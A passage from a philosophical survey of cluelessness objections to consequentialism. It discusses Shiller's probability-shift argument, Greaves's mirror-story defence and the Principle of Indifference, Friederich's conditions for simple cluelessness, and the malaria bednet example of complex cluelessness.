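The advantage of stopping the bomber would disappear much sooner if the steps were unequal or connected, as they surely are. The millions of deaths in a war or famine, for example, are connected. If just one future catastrophe that kills 20 million people depends on whether we stop the bomber, and is as likely to result from stopping him as from not stopping him, the chance that stopping him turns out better falls back to about 50 per cent.

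Cowen also imagines a disaster that destroys 99.9999 per cent of all intelligent life in the universe. An even greater blossoming might follow, but he thinks that this possibility becomes fatuous at some point, and that the disaster is more likely than not a horrible catastrophe even in the much longer run. Greaves's "never" looks too strong here. In the random walk, both futures are full of people doing good and harm, but the disaster removes nearly all the people from one of them. Anyone who thinks lives are mostly worth living would find it hard to keep a credence near one half that the disaster left the universe better off.

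## Whether an act changes the odds of the future or only its details

If determinism is true, helping the old lady leads to one future and walking on leads to another, and after a few centuries the two have hardly anybody in common. If the world contains real chance, each act leaves open a huge number of futures, some more probable than others. The choice could then change who exists but barely change the probability of a war or a lasting democracy in 2300. Shiller argues that this is usually the case.

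Lenman considered futures that branch endlessly but set them aside because he thought they would make matters even harder for consequentialists, whereas Shiller thinks they make matters easier. Shiller calls an event chancy if something else had an objective chance of happening instead. The chance has to come from the fundamental laws of nature, so a coin toss counts only if the laws allow the same coin, thrown in exactly the same way, to land on either side. Shiller doesn't claim to know that such events exist, but he thinks they are plausible enough to take seriously.

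In Lenman's story, Hitler could not have been born if Richard had killed Angie. But even after Richard spared her, Hitler's chance of being born was minute, since every couple in the generations between Angie and Hitler had to meet and conceive at the right moment. Shiller compares those generations to shuffling a pack of cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle doesn't change which card you are likely to draw afterwards. Similarly, sparing Angie may have raised the chance of Hitler's birth slightly above zero without changing the chance that somebody very like him would come to power.

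### Measuring a change in the odds

Shiller measures a change in the odds by the probability shift, which is found by adding up how much each possible outcome's probability differs between the two acts and halving the total. If one way of tossing a coin gives heads 60 per cent of the time and another gives heads 50 per cent, the probabilities of heads and tails each differ by 0.1, so the shift is 0.1. Halving avoids counting the same change twice, since whatever probability some outcomes gain, the others lose. A shift of 0 means that the odds are the same, and a shift of 1 means that no outcome possible after one act is possible after the other.

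The size of the shift depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Shiller calls such a division a partition. Suppose someone puts down a cold drink without a coaster, and over the centuries this moves billions of tons of dust without changing who holds political office. The shift may be enormous under a partition that records where every speck of dust is, but practically zero under a coarse one that records only political facts.

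Shiller considers only partitions by what he calls socio-axiological features, meaning the moral, social, cultural and political features we would notice if we compared two histories. Genocides and changes of government count, but the gauge of railway tracks does not. If buying a certain cereal changed the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, the effects of buying it would be massive, but they would not be if the change were 10⁻²⁰.

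If real chance decides which sperm reaches the egg, a delay of twenty seconds may change which child a couple has, but each possible child may have been about as likely with the delay as without it. Killing Angie is different, since it reduces the chance of each of her possible descendants to zero.

### From many futures to similar odds

Shiller's argument runs as follows:

1. Large random samples from the same population tend to resemble the population, and so to resemble each other.
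2. The futures that a routine act leaves open have important features in the same proportions as if somebody had drawn those futures at random from all the futures that were open before.
3. If chancy events are common, every act leaves open a vast number of futures, far more than there are importantly different kinds of future.
4. Two alternative routine acts therefore leave open futures with nearly the same mix of important features, and the probability shift between the acts is small on any coarse partition of this kind.

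The first premise is a standard result in statistics. A random poll of 1,000 people in an evenly divided country is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points, and the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people polled.

Shiller supports the third premise with some deliberately rough calculations. He rates each second of an eighty-year life on a scale from −2,000 to 2,000 and adds up the ratings, which gives about 10¹³ possible totals for one life and about 10³¹ for a quintillion lives. A pack of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If each order led to a different future, there would be about 10³⁶ possible futures for every possible total.

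The order of events matters too, since a world where democracy comes before war differs from one where it comes after. So Shiller also imagines a million societies, each of which can take on any of 10¹⁰ sets of features every year for 10,000 years. That gives 10 to the power of 100 billion possible histories. But if seven billion people each shuffled a pack of cards, there would be 10 to the power of 469 billion possible arrangements. One fifty-fifty event per person per month would produce more possible futures than there are histories in this model within about four years.

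These figures are generous to his opponents, and the third premise looks safe if real chance is common. If the second premise is also true, the conclusion is very strong. A random sample of 10⁶⁷ equally probable futures would typically differ from the whole population by about 10⁻³⁴. Even if this were a difference in the probability that a quintillion people ever live, it would amount to only about 10⁻¹⁶ of a life. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise.

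### Whether the futures are a fair sample

Shiller claims that the futures left open by an act are as good as a random sample, though not literally one, since the act, the laws of nature and the earlier state of the world determine which futures they are. He compares them to the first thousand people whose social security numbers appear in the digits of pi. The digits are fixed, but a pollster could still use these people to estimate political opinion, because there is no reason to think that the digits over-represent one party's supporters.

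A sample must meet two conditions to be as good as random. First, as far as we can tell, each member must be as likely to have a given feature as a randomly chosen member of the population. Second, once we know how common the feature is in the population, learning that some members of the sample have it must not change how likely we think the others are to have it.

Our ignorance may meet the first condition, but it can't meet the second. Suppose a friend has two coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. She picks one without telling you which. Your credence that the next toss will land heads should be one half, as it would be for a fair coin. But after a thousand tosses the proportion of heads will be close to either 98 or 2 per cent, because every toss uses the same coin. In the same way, we may have no idea whether an act makes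 genocide more or less likely even though it makes a big difference one way or the other. All the futures that follow the act share it, as the tosses share the coin, so Shiller needs a reason to think that the act stops affecting the odds.

The first of his three reasons is that an act's consequences depend on coincidences. If you shake dice in a cup, the way one die was facing at the start affects how they all land, but through so many collisions that it doesn't favour any number. Angie's effect on history likewise depended on whom she met and when.

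A wheel of fortune works in a similar way. Schwarz explains in *Microequiprobability* that the outcome switches rapidly between red and black as the speed of the spin increases, so any reasonably smooth spread of speeds gives the two colours about the same probability. This is a better reason than ignorance for assigning equal odds, because it explains why people who spin the wheel differently all get about the same odds. But it requires that nobody can control the speed finely enough to choose a colour, and that the red and black sectors stay narrow. We know these conditions hold for the wheel, but for history we have to assume something like them.

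Shiller's second reason is that later events can undo an act's influence, which he illustrates with a two-coin game. The third is that an act's influence would have to survive across very different histories. After Angie was spared, the Sasanian empire might have spread across Africa, or an industrial revolution might have begun early in the East. Her survival could make a genocidal dictator much more likely in the twentieth century only if its effects favoured one on average across all these histories. Unless she was genetically unusual, her possible descendants would be as varied as the people who would otherwise have lived.

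The third reason is persuasive when applied to dictators, because a family trait that helps somebody seize power in a republic might get him killed at an emperor's court. It is less persuasive when applied to effects that would matter in much the same way in almost any history, such as the discovery of a cheap way to make a deadly virus.

### The two coins

Shiller's game uses two coins, one that lands heads 98 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 98 per cent of the time. You start with either coin and make 100 tosses. After each head you toss the heads-biased coin next, and after each tail you toss the tails-biased coin. How much does the last toss depend on which coin you started with?

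Let p be the chance that a given toss matches the bias of the first coin. If it matches, the next toss uses the first coin and has a 98 per cent chance of matching. If it doesn't, the next toss uses the other coin and has a 2 per cent chance of matching. The chance that the next toss matches is therefore 0.98p + 0.02(1 − p), or 0.02 + 0.96p. Each toss shrinks the gap between the chance of a match and one half by 4 per cent, so the chance that the nth toss matches is 0.5(1 + 0.96ⁿ).

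| Toss | Chance of matching the first coin's bias | Probability shift between the two starting coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 83% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 100 | 50.8% | 0.017 |
| 200 | 50.01% | 0.0003 |

Shiller correctly says that the last of the 100 tosses matches the first coin's bias a little under 51 per cent of the time, but he is wrong that the choice of starting coin produces a shift of less than 0.01. The chance of heads is 50.8 per cent with one starting coin and 49.2 per cent with the other, so the shift is about 0.017. He may have been thinking of how far each chance is from one half, which is about 0.008. The error doesn't matter much, since the shift falls below 0.01 at the 113th toss.

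He makes a more important mistake when he compares the game to a random walk and says that the first step hardly affects where the walker can be expected to finish. In the walk that Greaves uses against the cancellation postulate, the steps are independent, so a walker whose first step is up will on average finish exactly two steps higher than one whose first step is down, however long they walk. But the first step has little effect on the probability of finishing above zero, which after 10,000 steps is less than one percentage point higher for the first walker.

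Hájek's example of a Galton board works like the random walk. Balls fall through rows of pegs that knock them left or right, and pile up in a bell shape at the bottom. Nobody can predict the path of any one ball, but if you release the balls further left, the whole bell moves left. Hájek thinks the same is true of many choices. The possible consequences of a killing spree, for example, are centred on a lower value than those of donating to Oxfam.

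The advantage disappears in the two-coin game but keeps its original size on the Galton board. Shiller's conclusion about odds holds in both cases, because even on the board the two bell curves overlap almost completely if they are wide enough. But the expected values still differ on the board, where the good of a safe crossing counts in full on average, however many pegs the balls hit afterwards. An act's unforeseen effects would change its expected value by more than that good only if small biases tended to grow, or if they affected something that can't be reversed.

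### Acts with lasting effects

Shiller accepts that some acts have lasting effects. He claims only that routine acts have no irreversible influence, on the grounds that we can't foresee such an influence and seldom find one in hindsight. But hindsight is weak evidence here, because we see only one history and couldn't tell from it whether somebody's breakfast in 1850 had slightly raised the chance of a later war.

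Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible effect. The two-coin game assumes that you can always switch back, but people who have died out can't return. Suppose that before each toss there is a 1 per cent chance that the coin in your hand becomes permanent, so that you have to use it for every later toss. You then have about a 60 per cent chance of ending up with the coin you started with and about a 40 per cent chance of ending up with the other. Your starting coin therefore changes the chance that a given coin becomes permanent by about 20 percentage points, and further tosses don't reduce this difference. Institutions could have the same effect if nobody could ever remove them.

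A shift in the odds can last only if there are at least two possible permanent outcomes, such as early extinction and a civilisation secure enough to survive for as long as the universe allows. Irreversibility alone isn't enough, because if every path eventually led to extinction, an act might change the date of extinction but not the odds that it happens.

Unlike choosing the starting coin, a routine act can at first shift the odds only by a tiny amount in either direction. But whether such a small shift matters depends on the stakes. If a quintillion people will live unless humanity dies out early, changing the probability of early extinction by one in a trillion changes the expected number of lives by a million. Shiller's example of a negligible shift, 10⁻²⁰, would change it by a hundredth of a life. So a shift far too small for a historian to notice can still matter more than one old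 lady's safe crossing.

This wouldn't be a problem if the second premise held exactly, since the shift would be around 10⁻³⁴ or less. But the three reasons support the premise only roughly. They make it very likely that routine acts have no noticeable effect on politics in 2300, but they don't come close to establishing that such acts change the probability of extinction by less than one in a quintillion.

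### Butterflies and tornadoes

Something like Shiller's result can hold even without real chance. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, considers a butterfly that flaps its wings in Brazil and a tornado that strikes Texas a month later. He assumes that the weather is deterministic and also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones later. Such systems also have a property called mixing. Any range of possible starting states spreads out over all the states the system can be in, just as a drop of ink stirred into a glass of water ends up spread evenly through the glass wherever you put it.

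A butterfly can flap in many slightly different ways, so "the butterfly flaps" covers a range of starting states, and so does "the butterfly doesn't flap". After long enough, both ranges spread out over the possible states of the weather, and almost the same small proportion of each contains a tornado in that part of Texas. Whether the butterfly flaps therefore barely changes the probability of the tornado, even if the rest of the atmosphere starts in exactly the same state.

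If the butterfly had not flapped, the tornado very probably would not have happened. The weather would in effect have been drawn again at random, and a tornado at a given place and time is unlikely in any draw. Park contrasts this with John, who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the probability of the tornado either, but only because the tornado would have struck whatever John did.

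The flap doesn't cause the tornado on theories that define a cause as something that makes its effect more likely. It does, given some adjustments that Park describes, on theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. He concludes that the question of whether it does has no correct answer. We use the idea of a cause to find out how to change things, and in ordinary life, when one event depends on another, the second also makes the first more or less likely. In chaotic systems, an event can depend on another that makes it neither more nor less likely. If Park is right, there is also no correct answer to whether Richard caused the Holocaust by sparing Angie.

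People can also change the odds of the weather by changing the climate. Park notes that the long-run probabilities shift with the seasons and with the chemical composition of the atmosphere, which burning coal changes. It isn't clear how much of human history is like weather in this sense. A mixing system can always return close to any earlier state, but humanity can't return from extinction. Park adds that even in a mixing system, some special ranges of starting states shrink instead of spreading.

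If an ordinary act affects the future as a butterfly affects the weather, it changes who suffers but not how likely anyone was to suffer. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, Barry and Cullity illustrate this distinction with a lottery in which somebody will draw a ball from a bag to decide who is harmed. Shaking the bag first would probably change who is harmed, but it wouldn't make anyone's prospects worse. They use the example in a debate about people who emit greenhouse gases and then offset them.

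### Whether there is a fact about the other future

Comparing odds also avoids a problem with objective betterness. Nobody can say which ball would have come out if you hadn't shaken the bag, and there may be no fact about which one would have. Hájek, who makes this objection, doubts that even an exact description of an act determines what would have followed. Under determinism, the future depends on the state of the whole world, and the exact moment you walk into a pub is a tiny part of that state.

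Greaves could reply that we should change only the act and keep everything else as it actually was. Hájek answers that an act slightly disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so very little stays unaffected. He also points out that under determinism you could have gone to the pub only if the past had been different or a law of nature had failed. Either change might be made in many ways, which could lead to different later histories.

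Others also doubt that these facts exist. *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (Hare 2011) starts from the idea that what an omniscient creature with appropriate interests would want you to do can differ from what you have most reason to do. Hájek quotes Hare's view that there is no fact about whether a wheel of fortune nobody spun would have stopped on red, because "if you had spun the wheel" doesn't specify how hard. Khoo (2022), in *No fact of the middle*, argues that the only true statements about what would have happened are those that follow from ordinary facts about what did happen. If there were others, he says, we wouldn't know them, and so we wouldn't know whether regret was fitting in cases where we clearly do know. Somebody who turned down a free lottery ticket with a 99 per cent chance of winning can presumably regret it without knowing whether the ticket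 would have won.

Other philosophers hold that there is a fact about what would have happened under every unchosen alternative, but that we can't know it. On their view, it still makes sense to ask which act was objectively better. But the view requires a separate fact for each thing that anybody could have done and didn't, and nothing in the actual world explains these facts.

Even if we knew exactly what each act would lead to, we often couldn't use that knowledge. Hájek imagines that God tells you that arriving at the pub at 17 milliseconds past the second will lead to a wonderful future, and that arriving at 18 will lead to a terrible one. You can't time your arrival that precisely. He calls this problem clumsiness, and thinks it is worse than cluelessness. Clumsiness is much less of a problem for odds, since the chance that a coin lands heads stays about the same however you toss it.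 The possible outcomes of going to the pub also have chances even if you never go, so we can compare acts by those chances without settling what would have happened. Hájek therefore proposes that consequentialists define the objectively right act as the one with the highest expected value, calculated from objective chances.

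## Simple cluelessness and effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves's reply to the cluelessness worry relies only on the credences of the person choosing, not on real chance, so it works just as well if determinism is true. She accepts that helping the old lady is about as likely as not to turn out worse than walking on. But she argues that helping still has the higher expected value, and that unforeseen effects, however large, don't change this.

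### Mirror stories

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who was in charge of the music at Passau cathedral. Kühberger told his successor that, as a boy, he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If this is true, the rescue led to millions of deaths. But nobody on the riverbank had any reason to connect saving the boy with mass murder. A bystander could have imagined the boy growing up to be a tyrant, but could just as easily have imagined the boy's death changing who married whom in the town, and so leading to the birth of some other tyrant.

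Greaves turns this thought into a general argument. Take any two results that an act might have without our being able to foresee them, such as a 22nd century with a murderous dictator (E1) and one without (E2). In one possible story, helping the old lady leads to E1 and walking on leads to E2. In the mirror story, helping leads to E2 and walking on leads to E1. Let p be the woman's credence in the original story and q her credence in its mirror image. In every remaining story both acts lead to the same result, so those stories make no difference to the comparison. The dictator therefore contributes this much to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on:

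p × (value of E1 − value of E2) + q × (value of E2 − value of E1) = (p − q) × (value of E1 − value of E2)

If p and q are equal, the contribution is zero, however terrible the dictator is. Greaves thinks they are equal, because the mirror story is "precisely as plausible as the original". If the same is true of every unforeseeable effect, only foreseeable effects determine which act has the higher expected value. In what she calls simple cluelessness, we don't know which act will turn out better, but every story that favours one act has an equally plausible mirror image that favours the other.

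For this to work, the woman doesn't need to know how likely a dictator is, because the result depends only on the difference between p and q. This is an advantage given Mogensen's view that it is naive to think we can deal with cluelessness just by maximising expected value. He thinks our evidence is often too poor to support precise probabilities. Someone who can't say whether p is one in a thousand or one in a billion can still be confident that q equals p.

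### How exact the symmetry has to be

Suppose the safe crossing is worth 1, and helping also has a single unforeseen effect that is equally likely to make the future 1,000,000 better or 1,000,000 worse than if the woman walks on. Helping then turns out either 1,000,001 better or 999,999 worse. Its expected advantage is 0.5 × 1,000,001 − 0.5 × 999,999 = 1, the same as without the unforeseen effect, although helping turns out better only half the time.

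The result changes if the odds are even slightly uneven.

| Credence that the unforeseen effect favours helping | Credence that it favours walking on | What the effect contributes | Expected advantage of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.500001 | 0.499999 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4999995 | 0.5000005 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.499999 | 0.500001 | −2 | −1 |

With credences of 0.499999 and 0.500001, the unforeseen effect counts for twice as much as the safe crossing and reverses the verdict. In general, the verdict reverses when the credence that the effect favours walking on exceeds the credence that it favours helping by more than the foreseeable benefit divided by the size of the effect. This threshold is one in a million here, and would be one in a billion if the effect were a thousand times larger. Many small effects can also reverse the verdict. If there are 10,000 of them, each worth one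 crossing, the verdict reverses once the two credences for each effect differ by more than one in 10,000 in favour of walking on.

Greaves's reply therefore requires almost exact symmetry, and the larger the unforeseen effects, the more exact the symmetry has to be. No historical evidence could establish symmetry this exact. Even with a coin, you would need about 250 billion tosses to reduce the typical error in the proportion of heads to the difference between 0.500001 and one half. If the woman is entitled to treat the odds as even, it must be because she has no reason to treat them otherwise.

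### Whether an expected value of zero hides our ignorance

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), Lenman called it a sophistry to treat an expected value of zero that reflects total ignorance of massive consequences like one that reflects knowledge that there are no significant consequences. In an online essay with the same title, Chappell replies that the two cases should differ in how we feel and how much we want to find out more, but needn't differ in what we do.

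The numbers support Chappell. If the woman could find out in advance which way the unforeseen effect would go, she would help when it favoured helping and walk on when it didn't. Half the time she would gain 1,000,001 and half the time nothing, so her average gain would be 500,000.5 instead of 1. The information would be worth almost half a million safe crossings. If she knew there were no unforeseen effects, it would be worth nothing. So unforeseen effects that cancel in expectation are very different from no unforeseen effects, but as long as she can't get the information, helping is the better choice in both cases.

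Lenman also thought that a consequentialist's reason to save a life would be extremely weak next to such enormous unknown stakes. Notes by MIT OpenCourseWare reply that a human life doesn't become less valuable just because other lives are also at stake. The calculation supports this, because helping has an expected advantage of 1 whether the unforeseen effect is worth 10 or a million. Lenman then suggested that if some trivial acts had no far-reaching effects, the reasons for them would not weaken in the same way, and we could have stronger reasons to do trivial things than to save lives. But this is a problem only if large unknown stakes weaken a reason, and in expected value they don't.

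### The Principle of Indifference

Lenman's more serious objection is that the argument from mirror stories depends on the Principle of Indifference, which he thinks is false. Greaves agrees that her argument depends on some form of it. As she states the principle, you must have equal credence in two propositions if they are evidentially symmetric for you, meaning that you have no more reason to believe one than the other. This includes cases where you have no evidence that bears on which of them is true.

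For example, suppose all you know is that someone is about to toss a coin with heads on one side and tails on the other. The coin may well be weighted, but you have no idea which way, so any credence in heads other than one half would seem arbitrary.

Greaves says that without some such principle, we couldn't criticise someone who had a credence of 0.9 that helping the old lady would lead to a dictator and walking on would prevent one, while admitting she had no reason to favour this story over its reverse. We want to call this person unreasonable, and the obvious explanation is that she should treat the two stories alike.

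Chappell thinks consequentialists can do without the principle. If somebody objects that the child you save may be an ancestor of a future Hitler, you can answer that this is no reason against saving the child unless doing so raises that risk. Until somebody shows that it does, you can go on expecting to have saved one life. This seems a fair way to divide the burden of proof. But leaving an effect out of the sum gives the same answer as including it with p equal to q, so anyone who leaves it out is already treating the mirror stories as equally likely. Chappell's claim differs from Greaves's mainly in being weaker, since Chappell holds that it is reasonable to ignore the effect, while Greaves thinks we are rationally required to give the two stories equal credence.

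### The problem of multiple partitions

The problem with the principle is that it gives different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each book's cover has a single colour. You have no evidence about whether the book is red, so the principle seems to require a credence of one half that it is. But you also have no evidence about which colour it is. If there are ten possible colours, the principle seems to require a credence of one tenth in each, including red.

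These two ways of reasoning can't both be right. The first is inconsistent, because it applies to blue and green as well as to red. You would then have a credence of one half in each of three colours, though the book can be only one of them. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions.

One solution would be to apply the principle only to natural ways of dividing the possibilities. But Greaves points out that a list of colours that counts turquoise separately is no more or less natural than one that doesn't, though either may look more natural than "red or not red". So perhaps the principle gives no answer about the book.

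This is harder to accept for quantities that vary continuously, because there are often several natural ways to measure them. Suppose you know only that a friend is driving 100 kilometres at a steady speed and will take between one and two hours. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, the chance that she takes less than an hour and a half is one half. But her speed must be between 50 and 100 kilometres per hour, and if you spread your credence evenly over the possible speeds, the chance is two thirds. Time and speed are equally natural measures, but they give different answers.

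Many philosophers have concluded that we should give up the principle of indifference. They often hold that we can learn which credences are reasonable only from experience of how often things happen or how they work. Roger White has suggested that the principle may be fine and that the mistake is to call propositions evidentially symmetric too readily. Greaves finds this persuasive but says it makes little difference to cluelessness, because deciding when two stories are symmetric is as hard as deciding when the principle applies.

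### Greaves's restricted principle

Greaves replies that the book example refutes only an unrestricted principle. Almost any true principle is a special case of a more general one that is false. For example, "Birds can fly" is false because of penguins, but this doesn't show that swallows can't fly. There can still be cases where we ought to have equal credences, and she thinks the coin is plainly one.

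Greaves also argues that medicine depends on the Principle of Indifference. To estimate from a trial how likely a drug is to help, you need initial credences about its effects, called a prior. The standard choice, she says, is a "flat" prior, which amounts to some form of the principle. Suppose ten patients take a new drug and eight recover. If you began by thinking every recovery rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, you should now think the next patient has a 75 per cent chance of recovering. But if you began as pessimistic as someone who had already seen the drug fail in 90 of 100 patients, you should put the chance at only 16 per cent. Unless something is wrong with arbitrary priors like the second one, she says, we have no grounds for taking our doctor's advice.

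The drug example is weaker than the coin. Not all statisticians use priors, as Greaves acknowledges, and those who do can often base them on earlier trials. The prior also matters less as evidence comes in. If 1,000 patients take the drug and 800 recover, the two starting points give estimates of about 80 and 74 per cent. We will never get evidence about the old lady's effect on the 22nd century, so the conclusion there depends entirely on where we start. We do reason from indifference in medicine, but we rely on it far more heavily when we ignore the distant future.

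Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction in most of the cases that matter. She thinks we can recognise good cases without a general rule, and that the old lady is one of them. This appeals to intuition, but there is also a good reason why mirror stories should avoid the problem of multiple partitions. In the book example, the trouble comes from splitting one possibility, "not red", into blue, green, yellow and so on, while leaving red whole. We can't do this to only one of a pair of mirror stories, because however finely we divide one, swapping the two acts divides the other in the same way. If there are a thousand ways in which helping might lead to a dictator and walking on might not, there are also a thousand ways in which walking on might and helping might not.

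The effects cancel in expectation only if we can swap the acts without changing how plausible the story is. In another of Greaves's examples, somebody moves a hand to the left, which disturbs the air and eventually leads to a hurricane in Bangladesh. It seems just as plausible that keeping the hand still would lead to the hurricane. But helping an old lady differs from walking past her in more than how the air moves. Helping her is kind, and she will probably remember it.

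### Yim's objection

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness breaks down here. Complex cluelessness arises when we have conflicting reasons about the unforeseen effects and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is donating to charity as recommended by effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

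Yim imagines that future research shows that old ladies often tell their grandchildren about kind things strangers have done, to encourage them to help others. It might also show that children who hear these stories become more charitable as adults and more sympathetic to effective altruism. Helping the old lady would then make it slightly more likely that one of her grandchildren becomes an effective altruist. If we can't tell whether effective altruists' donations do more good than harm in the long run, we can't tell whether helping the old lady does either. Yim thinks most acts that affect other people are likely to start a chain like this, and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

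The opposite story is less plausible. Nobody would expect grandchildren to become more charitable because a stranger walked past their grandmother without helping. So Yim seems right that helping the old lady is not a pure case of simple cluelessness.

We also can't dismiss the chain just because it is unlikely. If helping raises the chance of some outcome by one in a million, and that outcome is worth two million crossings, it adds the expected value of two crossings, which is more than the crossing itself. But chains weaken quickly. Suppose each link raises the chance of the next by ten percentage points, which is generous for the effect of a story on a child. Four links then raise the chance of the final outcome by 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and ten links raise it by one in ten billion. For the chain to stay important, each outcome has to be at least ten times as significant as the one before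 it. Some chains may be like this, but we have no reason to think most are.

A defender of Greaves could also say that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness applies to effects, while Yim's objection concerns whole decisions. Helping the old lady may have effects of both kinds. Whatever we decide about the grandchildren, the possible dictator whose birth depends on a few seconds' delay still has a mirror image and so adds nothing to the comparison. On this view, the argument from mirror stories still shows that such effects cancel in expectation, but it can't show by itself that a decision is free of complex cluelessness. This is a significant loss for Greaves, who uses helping the old lady as an example of a decision where unforeseen effects give us no reason to worry.

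### Friederich's weaker conditions

Friederich criticises Greaves's account of simple cluelessness on similar grounds, but he wants to keep the distinction. He thinks requiring exactly equal probabilities is too strict, because helping the old lady makes a later friendship with her more likely. Counting the friendship as a foreseeable effect, as Greaves's wider definition allows, saves her claim that unforeseeable effects cancel exactly. But every slight tendency then counts as a foreseeable effect, and nobody could list all of these effects, let alone add them up.

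Friederich thinks the old lady seems a simple case because we have no reason to expect a substantial difference. He therefore proposes two conditions for simple cluelessness about a pair of acts, A1 and A2:

- SC1: nothing we know suggests that A1 will systematically tend to have substantially better unforeseeable effects than A2.
- SC2: nothing we know suggests the reverse, that A2 will systematically tend to have substantially better ones than A1.

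The possible friendship doesn't violate either condition, because one more friendship is a small effect. The story's effect on Yim's grandchildren is harder to classify. It would violate the conditions only if we had reason to think it was both real and large.

How much the conditions help depends on what "substantially" means. A difference of 2 is tiny compared with an unforeseen effect of a million, but it is enough to outweigh a safe crossing worth 1. The difference therefore has to be compared with the foreseeable benefit, which makes the conditions easier to meet when more is at stake in the short run. A tendency that casts doubt on helping someone across the road may not matter when the choice is whether to save a drowning child.

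The conditions also don't remove the need for a principle of indifference. We can lack any reason to think the difference is substantial without having a reason to think it is small. To conclude that the expected difference is near zero, we still have to treat the possibilities on each side more or less alike. But they need only be alike enough to keep the expected difference below the foreseeable benefit, which is easier to believe than that they are exactly alike.

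### Sensitive and insensitive causation

To explain why some cases are simple, Friederich uses a distinction that James Woodward developed from David Lewis's work. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in background conditions would break it, and insensitive if it would survive them. Pressing a light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room, so this link is fairly insensitive, although it requires electricity and a working bulb. The link between smoking and lung cancer is also fairly insensitive, since it holds for people with many different genes and ways of life.

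The link between helping the old lady and the birth of Max, the child conceived because of the delay, is extremely sensitive. Helping her would not have led to his birth if the bus had been two seconds earlier, a driver had taken another road or Max's parents had gone to bed a minute later. Friederich thinks that most cases of simple cluelessness involve links like this one, and that complex cluelessness typically involves less sensitive ones. You have a reason to expect good or bad effects of a certain kind from an act only if you have at least a rough idea of how it would lead to them, and you can't have one if the link depends on thousands of details you don't know. A couple wondering whether children would make them happier can form such an idea by looking at how having children affects other couples.

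Sensitivity also helps explain why mirror stories are equally plausible. The woman at the roadside doesn't know where every bus and driver is to the second. Under some arrangements she can't rule out, helping leads to a dictator and walking on doesn't, and under others the reverse is true. Since a few seconds' difference in one bus is enough to switch between them, we should expect the two kinds of arrangement to be mixed in about equal proportions. As with the wheel of fortune, this is a better reason than mere ignorance for treating the stories as equally plausible, but it doesn't show that the proportions are equal to within one in a million.

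The distinction is a matter of degree, as Friederich accepts, and people can sometimes control background conditions well enough to make a sensitive link predictable. He mentions particle accelerators, where physicists hold very specific conditions steady to study short-lived particles. Nobody can control the background conditions this closely for a city full of people on their way home.

Friederich also mentions Woodward's suggestion that highly sensitive links may not be causal at all, in which case Max is not a consequence of helping the old lady and there is nothing to be clueless about. This seems too easy, since a consequentialist who cares how the future goes has no obvious reason to leave Max out, whatever we call the link. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a similar doubt about relying on a narrow idea of causation. They suggest that our reasons for giving to famine relief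 don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused the famine.

### The fork in the road

Friederich gives a counterexample to the idea that simple cluelessness always involves sensitive causation. Alice is trying to catch a boat for an important trip when she comes to a fork in the road. One of the roads leads to the harbour, but there is no signpost. This is simple cluelessness, since she has no reason to think that either road will have better consequences. Yet the link between her choice and catching the boat is insensitive, because the road to the harbour leads there whatever the weather and whether she sets off now or ten seconds later.

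Alice's case satisfies SC1 and SC2 because she doesn't know something about the roads that she could easily learn. If catching the boat is worth 100 to her, asking a passer-by who knows the way is worth 50, because it turns an even chance of catching the boat into a certainty. The woman at the roadside has nobody to ask about Max. Alice also can't ignore the unforeseen effect as the woman can, because catching the boat is the whole point of choosing a road. The symmetry implies only that she may as well toss a coin if nobody comes past.

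Friederich admits that the example is a little unrealistic, since Alice must have no clues, and people at a real fork usually have some. If she hears gulls on the left but sees that the road on the right is wider and has fresh tyre marks, she has a reason to take each road. Swapping the two roads no longer leaves everything else the same, so symmetry doesn't justify giving each road a credence of one half.

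## Complex cluelessness and reasons that cannot be weighed

### Saving a child from malaria

With gulls on the left and fresh tyre marks on the right, Alice has a reason for each road and no obvious way to compare them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. She thinks it is a much more serious problem than not knowing who will be born because of a few seconds' delay. It arises between two acts, A1 and A2, when three conditions hold:

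- CC1: some of what we know suggests that the unforeseeable effects of A1 will, as a rule, be substantially better than those of A2.
- CC2: other things we know suggest the opposite, that A2 will as a rule have the substantially better effects.
- CC3: we have no clear way of weighing these conflicting reasons.

On Greaves's wider definition, an effect is foreseeable only if we have a clear *overall* reason to think that one act makes it more likely. CC3 rules out such a reason, so an effect can be unforeseeable even when we have reasons to expect it.

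Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Mogensen cites 2018 estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell that a net costs about $4.50 to buy and distribute, and that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. According to Greaves, the standard calculation counts only the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, and values preventing each death by what the child gains from living perhaps another 60 years.

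Saving a child has other effects, and some of them follow a pattern. The world has one more person for those 60 years, who will probably have children too. But parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Mogensen reports that the Gates Foundation thinks preventing child deaths will now make populations smaller, and that many studies find a fall in births that offsets the lives saved. Others find that births fall by less than one for each death prevented, which would mean that populations grow. The studies use such different methods that it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

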